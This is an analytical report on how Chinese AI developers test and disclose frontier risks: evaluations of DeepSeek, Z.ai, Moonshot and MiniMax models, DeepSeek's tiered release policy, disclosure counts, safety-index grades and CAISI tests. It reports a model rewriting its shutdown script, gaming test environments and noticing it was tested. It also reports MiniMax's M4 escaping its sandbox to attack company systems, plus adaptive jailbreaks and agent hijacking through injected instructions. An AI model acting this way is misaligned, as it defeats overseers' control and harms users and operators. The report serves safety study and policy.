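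Concordia compared DeepSeek's model with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested: cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

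The results on safeguards were worse. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

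Concordia's assessment answers some objections to benchmark testing. Concordia looked for benchmark questions that the model might have seen in training, and searched the test records for refusals and shortcuts that could distort the scores. It found that the model sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. It also concluded that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky in use, particularly when the model is open and people run it without guardrails.

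Even so, Concordia tested the model only by sending it questions through an API, which lets programmers use a model on someone else's servers. V4 Pro 0813 has open weights, so others can retrain it, and this method does not show what it could do after that.

The other limitation was that Concordia published its findings fifteen weeks after the model's release, which Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* dates to 13 August. Concordia's announcement does not mention any earlier results that DeepSeek could have used in deciding on the release. The findings may still help DeepSeek with its next model.

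## What Chinese developers test, publish and promise

No Chinese rule obliged DeepSeek to commission Concordia's assessment. Developers mostly follow their own promises and policies in dealing with catastrophic risk before a release, and these changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Between August and December, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each reported strong hacking skills in a new model and then delayed, weakened or restricted it. DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its weights.

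### The pledges of 2024

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by sixteen companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed, but Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese frontier developer to do so. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

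Companies that sign the Seoul commitments mainly promise to identify red lines, meaning capabilities that would be too dangerous, and to plan what they will do if a model reaches them. They also promise red-teaming to find severe threats.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic counterpart, the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT announced it, and its industry alliance AIIA led it. According to Singer, 16 of the companies were new to such promises, so Zhipu is presumably the only one that signed both. The two texts share many commitments and some wording. Both include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and staff structures responsible for safety. The Chinese text has fuller requirements on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

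The Chinese pledge does not share the Seoul promise's focus on red lines, which makes it a much weaker promise about testing. A company can keep the Chinese pledge by red-teaming a model and then releasing it whatever the testers find, whereas the Seoul promise requires the company to decide beforehand which findings would stop a release. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

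Still, the Chinese pledges have MIIT's implicit backing, and AIIA's work has influenced law before. Its working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The follow-up was slow. CAICT promised to check the AIIA pledges through testing but has published most of its grades without company names. Singer hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025 and publish safety frameworks, as Western companies were doing. DeepSeek published its framework 22 months after that summit.

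### Refusals and compliance in 2025

Alibaba described its safety work in an April 2025 report written with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under MIIT. According to AI Safety in China, the company said it did extensive red-teaming before deployment and had built two tools for it. Moyu is a platform where attackers and defenders work on a simulated version of a real service. RedChain generates attacks automatically, including multilingual, image-based and multi-turn ones.

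These tools could in principle test whether a model will help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. But Alibaba mostly used its safety measures to comply with Chinese regulations, and the report does not discuss catastrophic risks. It suggests that licences for open models may need stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source licences, in proportion to what the model can do. Such limits would help against careless businesses but do little to stop an attacker, who has no reason to respect a licence.

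DeepSeek described its own safety testing in its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in 2025, months after the company released the model's weights. *DeepSeek‑R1* (2025) is mainly about how DeepSeek taught a model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. A summary of its safety chapter, *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, lists six standard safety benchmarks and a set of in-house tests covering 28 subcategories in four areas. R1 did about as well as other leading models on the standard benchmarks, and its main weakness was intellectual property rights.

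The summary mentions no tests of whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, or whether it would resist its operators. It describes a risk control system that combines a keyword filter with a second check by a model, but neither is included with the downloaded weights.

DeepSeek may have done more testing than it has published. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper could not establish when the evaluation took place or what it covered, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao link the secrecy to Beijing's caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. If so, what Chinese companies publish is weak evidence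 of how much they test, but users and other governments still can't rely on an evaluation that hasn't been published.

### Z.ai delays its weights

In August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, because tests showed the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).

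Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. But the model also became much better at building exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company had not intended so large an increase. The table shows Z.ai's own test results.

| Model | CyberGym, finding flaws (%) | ExploitBench, building exploits (%) |
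|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Not reported | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Not reported | 24.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.6 | 76.5 |

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The delay applied only to the weights; customers could already use GLM-5.3 through a subscription or Z.ai's API. Neither *Axios* nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the individual checks, their results, or any finding that would have extended the delay. As a signatory in Seoul, Z.ai had promised to determine in advance which findings would do so.

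The delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the model. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. Each flaw fixed before the weights come out is one fewer for attackers to exploit. But two weeks is a short time for that work, and many organisations take longer to install an existing patch. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

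OpenAI and Anthropic instead handle the same problem by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits, with no end date. A company that publishes its models' weights cannot restrict access this way for long.

Z.ai first offered a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. While still holding back GLM-5.3, it revealed that it had made Ox Alpha and published the weights under an MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model freely. Neither account explains why Z.ai treated the two models differently. The reason may be that Flash is worse at hacking, since it has 320 billion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, but neither account includes a cyber score for Flash. A smaller model is also cheaper for an attacker to run.

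### Moonshot removes hacking data

On 24 October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills (ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

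To check whether the precautions had worked, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without them. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unprotected version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. This comparison isolates the effect of the precautions much better than a comparison with another company's model would.

The precautions had a modest effect. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded on 81% of the test and did better than its predecessor. The released model would therefore be better at hacking than Kimi K3, though worse than it would have been without the precautions. The true difference between the versions with and without the precautions could be larger than these scores suggest, because the version without them scored 90.5%, which left little room for a higher score.

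The base model may explain some of this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, leaving hacking data out of the later training would limit what the model learned then, but would not erase what the base had already learned.

Filtering the data still has an effect after users download the model, but those with enough hacking data and computing power can try to train the skill back in. Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much effort that would take, which is the more important measurement for an open model.

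The company may also have considered the law. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The proposal was still open for comment, and *ChinaTechNews* does not report that it influenced Moonshot.

### MiniMax reports attacks on its own systems

MiniMax described the most alarming behaviour of the three. During benchmark tests and reinforcement learning, its new flagship model, M4, broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It found and patched many previously unknown, severe flaws in open-source code. It also combined several vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox (the isolated environment it was running in), gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences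 as a result, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4 and would provide them separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions". Ma does not explain which capabilities the company restricted or how. The method matters because users could undo a trained refusal much more easily than they could add a skill that the public model never learned.

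It is also unclear whether MiniMax's testers had told M4 to attack. If M4 broke out without being told to, perhaps to raise its score, that would be direct evidence about loss of control. Either way, the attack happened while the company was still training and testing the model, a stage that Chinese filing rules do not cover.

Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly disclosed new restrictions against misuse. ByteDance is not on this list, although its Doubao model gave the highest share of unsafe answers among the newest Chinese models in the Beijing institute's catastrophic scenarios. A newspaper's omission is weak evidence of what ByteDance does internally, but the company has less on the public record than its rivals.

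### DeepSeek's December policy

The three companies made decisions about individual models. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for its future releases. They appear in a twelve-page summary of its systemic risk management policy, on the transparency pages of its website.

The policy covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control includes models copying or improving themselves without supervision.

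In each of the four areas, DeepSeek's evaluators have to determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given release channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level (程 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). These questions correspond to capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations. DeepSeek distinguishes the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so (刘 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

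The answer to the third question differs between DeepSeek's online service and its published weights, because the filters on its website and API do not come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore assesses the two separately, so approval for the online service does not carry over to the weights. Before it publishes weights, it tests the model in all four areas with the server-side protections switched off. Concordia's shutdown tests show why this is necessary, since guardrails had a large effect on the results.

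A model keeps its trained refusals when its filters are switched off, and no published account of the policy mentions testing a model that has been retrained to be more dangerous. DeepSeek's tests will therefore show what the model can do for someone who downloads it and uses it unmodified, but a skilled attacker may be able to make the same weights much more dangerous.

The company also says it will screen and filter its training data, train models to behave safely, and run filters on its own service. For open models, it will publish a model card (a document describing the model and its limits) and cover the four risks in its licence and terms of use. After a release, it will follow public reports and research about the model and take feedback from outsiders, which may reveal problems in time to fix the next model.

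### The European parallel

DeepSeek's list of risks closely resembles one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also specifies four systemic risks. Three of them, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, match DeepSeek's. The fourth covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, whereas DeepSeek's covers only chemical and biological risks.

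No account of the policy reports that DeepSeek took its list from the code. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) mentions European law only to warn organisations subject to the AI Act that they may still need to test the downloaded weights themselves. It does report a Chinese source for part of the policy, in which DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

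Any European influence could have come through Concordia AI. In 2026, the European AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on requirements for outside evaluators of models with systemic risk. Concordia's report for DeepSeek uses the same term and the same list of risks, with biology and chemistry counted separately. But the Shanghai laboratory was already testing for similar risks in July 2025, so the list could also have developed within China.

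### Three tiers

DeepSeek compares each candidate model with other companies' strongest open model and frontier closed models, then assigns it to one of three tiers. The tier determines how DeepSeek treats the model.

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
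| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk area instead of an overall ranking (TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026)). This is sensible, because a model with mediocre overall scores may still be exceptionally good at hacking.

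In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the model comes to a level of risk that the company considers unacceptable. At L3, the weights stay private unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can then pause, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

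### A strong hacking model under the policy

GLM-5.3 is a convenient example because Z.ai published its scores alongside those of its rivals. Suppose DeepSeek had trained GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and the policy had already been in force.

The model scores 54.4% on ExploitBench. The best open model in Z.ai's comparison, Kimi K3, scores 32.2%, and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.5%. The new model scores above the open reference and below the closed frontier, so it belongs in L2 for cyberattacks. It would need the extra steps even if it were harmless in biology and the other two areas.

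DeepSeek could first offer the model online, behind its filters, under a separate approval. Before publishing the weights, its staff would have to judge how close the model comes to a cyber red line, such as being able to carry out a complete attack on a defended network on its own. They would strengthen the model's protections, prioritizing those that still work after it is downloaded, such as Moonshot's filtering of training data. They would also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release, perhaps to security firms first. The ethics committee would then decide.

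On the other benchmark, CyberGym, the same model scores 84.5%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure it has reached the closed frontier and belongs in a different tier, L3, where DeepSeek may not publish the weights without a documented safety margin. A difference of 0.9 points on one benchmark could therefore decide which conditions apply. A team that wanted to publish could reasonably argue that ExploitBench should count for more, since building a working attack is closer to real harm than finding a flaw. The published accounts do not explain how DeepSeek chooses or weighs its benchmarks. *ChinaTechNews* reports that the company relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits.

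### Tiers that rise with the competition

If the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, the open reference on ExploitBench would rise from 32.2% to 54.4%, and a new DeepSeek model that scores 50% would move from L2 to L1. It would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it would be as good at hacking as before. The upper boundary moves in the same way. If the best closed models improved from about 78% to 90%, a model that scores 80% would drop from L3 to L2.

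This means the least cautious developer of open models anywhere in the world can loosen the standard DeepSeek applies to its own models. If another company publishes a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker model as L1. If several companies adopt the same rule, only the first to reach a new level has to consider the risks.

DeepSeek can reasonably argue that criminals who can already download a stronger model gain little from a weaker one, so withholding it would sacrifice the benefits of openness for almost no safety. But the weaker model may be cheaper to run, easier to adapt, or good at a step where the stronger one fails. DeepSeek seems aware of this, because its risk estimates have to record both what a model adds to existing dangers and what it contributes cumulatively, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. Its approach still lacks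 a fixed level of capability that triggers a red-line analysis regardless of what competitors have released.

Concordia's results suggest that DeepSeek's current flagship, V4 Pro 0813, would be an L1 model in every area if DeepSeek compares capabilities. It could then be released under the usual procedure, despite its poor resistance to adaptive jailbreaks.

Manipulation is an example of this difficulty. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor, because its attempts were easier to spot. But it was clearly more willing than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics, despite a large improvement since the previous version. It would therefore fall in L1 if DeepSeek compares capabilities, but might not if DeepSeek compares overall risk, which includes willingness. Accounts of the policy differ on which comparison DeepSeek makes, with 刘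 describing L1 as lower capability and 程 as lower risk.

### Who approves a release

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). China's ethics review measures of April 2026 already required AI companies to set up such committees, so DeepSeek may have given new duties to a committee it had to have anyway.

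DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. This is useful because people with a launch date to meet are poorly placed to judge whether a bad result should delay it. But the committee above them includes staff from the product and model teams, and everyone on it except an invited expert works for the company. No regulator or outside evaluator has to agree to its decisions. 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce such rules strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. This conflict will be strongest for an L2 or L3 model, which by definition could put DeepSeek ahead of its open rivals.

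Outsiders will also find the L3 condition hard to check, because DeepSeek keeps its record of the safety margin private and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. 程 calls measuring that margin one of the policy's real tests. Engineers can work out a bridge's safety margin by comparing the load with the strength of the steel, but for a model that might help with a biological weapon, both the red line and the distance from it are matters of judgement.

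### What DeepSeek's policy adds

DeepSeek published no test results with the policy, although Concordia's findings had come out a week earlier. It did promise a model card for each future general-purpose release. The card will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, list the risks covered, summarize the results, including any from outside testers, and explain the decision to publish. If DeepSeek does this properly, readers will be able to compare its reasoning with the scores, which was impossible for R1.

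The policy also goes further than the AIIA pledges that DeepSeek signed in 2024. It ties test results to specific decisions about weights and makes withholding the weights the default for the most dangerous models. *ChinaTechNews* describes it as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open weights. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's filtering each applied to a single model, and neither company has to repeat them. DeepSeek can also change its rules, but it would now have to do so publicly or risk someone noticing that a model card lacks the promised statement.

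## Counts and grades of published safety results

DeepSeek has promised a model card for every future release, which would be a large change because Chinese developers have seldom published safety results. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to count those results across 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

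According to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian news report on the count, results could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. To be counted, a result had to be public and tied to a particular version of a model, so a company's general description of its red-teaming would not be enough.

| What the researchers found | Releases | Share (%) |
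|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1 |
| A result after launch | 16 | 1.9 |
| A result, with no timing reported | 6 | 0.7 |
| No matching result, but apparently some other safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5 |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9 |

The figures six and thirteen come from subtraction, since the news reports don't describe either group. The thirteen may be models whose developers wrote about safety without giving a result for that version.

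The late results had a median delay of 42 days, and the longest delay was 349 days. When a model's weights are open, six weeks is plenty of time for anyone who wants a copy to download one. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 came out after the count had closed, with a delay two and a half times the median.

Very few of the results concern catastrophic risk. Of the nine sets of results published by launch, four covered how the model behaves. SecurityLab reports that only three documents included tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities. If each document covers one release, that is about one release in 290. SecurityLab also reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these capabilities.

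SemiAnalysis concluded that Chinese safety policy does more to regulate services already in use than to slow the development and release of frontier models. It considered this alongside a state plan for rapid adoption, which aims for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

### Counting only flagships

The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, but none has had 95 flagship models. Developers of open models often publish one generation in several sizes, with separate versions for chat, coding or images. Nobody would expect a developer to run a full set of biological weapons tests on a small model that reads receipts.

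The period also begins in 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any developer anywhere tested for such dangers. Those early releases lower the average but are not evidence of current practice.

The news reports give no separate figure for flagships. The table shows the highest possible share, calculated as if every published result belonged to a different flagship.

| Flagships per company since 2021 | Total flagships | Any result (%) | Result by launch (%) | Cyber or biology test (%) |
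|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 69 | 20 | 7 |
| 10 | 90 | 34 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 180 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| All releases counted | 857 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Counting ten flagships per company could make the headline figure almost ten times as high, but would change the finding about catastrophic risk very little. It would then be misleading to say that Chinese developers publish almost nothing about their main models. Still, at most one in ten of these models would have a result by launch, and about one in thirty would have a cyber or biology test.

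The figure for reasoning models suggests that the true shares are well below these limits. Among reasoning models, 93% of releases had no published result, compared with 94.9% of all releases. Reasoning models are mostly recent and tend to be stronger, so if developers published results mainly for their best work, the share with a published result should be considerably higher for reasoning models than for all releases. It is only about two percentage points higher. This is not conclusive, because reasoning models also come in many sizes.

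The researchers may have missed some documents, particularly old web pages in Chinese. If they had missed as many results as they found, the share for all releases would still be only about 7%.

Neither China Economic Review nor SecurityLab reports an American figure. A fair comparison would match flagship models with flagship models, because a company that sells access to a few closed models has far fewer releases to document than one that publishes a new family of open models every few months. It would also start both counts in the same year.

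### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* avoids much of the denominator problem because it grades whole companies and assesses the testing of their current flagship models. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire up to 3 June 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains.

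Seven outside experts then graded each domain from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, whose Beijing institute tests Chinese models. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute running the assessment told them to judge against an absolute standard, so a company could not earn a good grade just by doing better than its rivals. It averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

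| Company | Country | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
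| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The overall grades do not divide neatly by country. Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of the American company xAI, and Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the world's most developed AI safety law. The leading American companies also fell far short of a good grade. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

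Small differences in overall score mean little. Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.01 points. If the six domains count equally, a single reviewer raising one grade from F to D would raise a company's overall score by more than twice that amount.

The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to catastrophic risk, and all three Chinese companies failed. This domain has six indicators, three of them for the developer's own tests:

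- whether it tests for dangerous capabilities
- how hard it tries to draw those capabilities out
- whether it runs human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help

The other three are independent review of the developer's evaluations, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The reviewers were supposed to grade the assessments companies had carried out and ignore promises.

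OpenAI led the domain because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. Reviewers also praised Anthropic for testing whether its models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers, and for working hard to draw those abilities out, but neither company got more than a C+. Reviewers saw "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, and the company had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, but it still got a D-, above the F given to the Chinese companies.

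A company can do some safety work and still get an F, because the grade covers any average below 0.7. For example, a company with four D's and three F's would get an F overall.

The Chinese companies did much better on current harms, a category that includes results on standard safety benchmarks, watermarking and user privacy. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this category, well above Meta. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected and said the company disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. One would expect this pattern in a country where the regulator tests chatbots for harmful answers and does not ask about weapons.

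The reviewers wrote that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment and showed little leadership by the companies. Regulation cannot fully explain the grades, because the three companies work under the same rules and got different grades. Z.ai had done some safety research for its products and was more open than the other two. It had also prepared for incidents and taken steps against threats from models used inside the company.

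The reviewers wanted all three companies to do more than follow official guidance. They called only following it "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. That may be asking a lot of companies that need the government's goodwill, but the criticism is fair about testing, because Chinese law does not stop a company from measuring more than the regulator requires.

### Changes since December 2025

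The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025. It found that most of the industry was far behind the leaders on basic transparency, and that even the leaders lacked independent oversight and concrete safeguards. Over the next seven months, Z.ai's grade fell from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-.

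These declines do not necessarily mean that the companies tested less. In 2026 the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and these may have lowered some grades. Reviewers may also have expected more of every company after models such as Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, and that alone could have lowered the grade of a company that had changed nothing since the previous edition.

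The July grades are partly out of date. The Future of Life Institute advised DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, and DeepSeek did so in December. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with its cyber scores in August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Both releases should help the companies' grades in the next edition, though DeepSeek's grade for risk assessment ought to depend on the tests it runs under the framework.

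Parts of the index also measure things other than testing. Companies get credit in the information sharing domain for taking part in the G7's reporting process on AI, following the European code of practice, answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Chinese companies have less reason to join the G7 process, since China is not a G7 member, and a company could test its models thoroughly without endorsing the statement. These items don't affect the risk assessment grade, which is the best reason to look at it before the overall grade.

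### What silence can mean

Published results show that at least 31 of the 857 models had a test of some kind, but the true number could be anything up to 857. China Economic Review notes that companies may have tested in private, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

The count also appears to cover only what developers disclose. Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for 16 Chinese models in its two rounds, all from companies on SemiAnalysis's list. Adding all 16 to the 31 would raise the share to 5.5%. CAICT's grades for coding models would be harder to add because most are anonymous.

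A published result can also provide almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. SemiAnalysis would count a developer's score on a standard test of rude answers as one result, the same as a month of work by virologists. If journalists and investors start to watch the percentage, a company could most easily raise it by running a simple benchmark on every small model and posting the scores. The share could rise from 3.6% to 50% without anyone learning whether a model can help to make a pathogen.

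Companies also choose what to publish. They have good reason to announce reassuring results, but may withhold alarming ones for fear of how regulators, customers or attackers would respond. Z.ai and MiniMax did publish alarming results, but these showed strong hacking skills, which also help market a model as capable. A high score on making nerve agents would be much harder to use in marketing.

Still, a company's silence is some evidence about how much testing it did. Testing a model properly is expensive, and a company that has paid for it and got a good result can easily win trust by publishing it. When nine competing companies say nothing about 813 models, the most likely explanation for most of the models is that the companies had little testing for catastrophic risk to report.

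### Reporting to regulators instead

A Chinese developer could reply that it answers to the government and has no duty to inform the public, which is largely true for content safety. Companies send the CAC an assessment for each chatbot they file, and almost none of these would appear in SemiAnalysis's count. State bodies such as CAICT also test models themselves.

The reply is much weaker for catastrophic risk. The filing assessment does not measure dangerous capabilities, so the reply holds only if companies run extra tests and submit the results voluntarily. Zhang Linghan's remark about timely reporting by researchers describes what the system needs, but no public record shows how often such reporting happens.

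The Future of Life Institute has tried to ask companies directly what they must do when their tests find that a model exceeds the level of risk they consider unacceptable. The question, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), covered models that the companies would never release. Companies could answer that a written policy required them to tell only a regulator, which gave them a clear opportunity to get credit for confidential reporting.

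In the 2026 edition, Z.ai returned the survey, which had six questions on testing by outsiders before release, but the other two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not. Z.ai still failed on risk assessment, so its answers did not persuade the reviewers that its testing was adequate. The reviewers may have discounted claims they could not check, a problem for any company that wants credit for unpublished work.

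A detailed report on how a model helped testers with a pathogen could itself be dangerous, so it is better to give it to a regulator than to publish it. But a company can keep the details confidential and still publish which dangers it tested for, who did the testing and whether the model stayed below the red line. For open models, a confidential report also doesn't reach most of the people who need it. A hospital in Brazil or a security agency in Europe can download the same weights as a company in Hangzhou, but neither can ask the CAC what the developer found.

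## Tests of Chinese models by foreign governments and independent laboratories

Foreign testers with enough computing power can download an open Chinese model and test it without waiting for the developer to publish its results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish its findings. The table lists five evaluations published between September 2025 and July 2026. CAISI carried out the last one with UK AISI.

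| Chinese model | Published | American models in the comparison | What the testers examined | How the Chinese model ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capabilities, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content | Weights |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Capabilities, political content | Probably weights |
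| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capabilities, cost | On CAISI's cloud servers |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, several Opus models, GPT-5.5 | Capabilities, hijacking, safeguards | Weights |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | The most cyber-capable models, unnamed | Hacking skill and safeguards | Probably a hosted version |

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI tested the three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's online service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation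 of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results).

The evaluation's best-known result concerns agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away their users' passwords.

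Hijacking mainly endangers the agent's users. It could contribute to mass harm if attackers took over many agents at once, or a single agent with access to a power grid. The test does not measure whether DeepSeek's models could help anyone plan such an attack.

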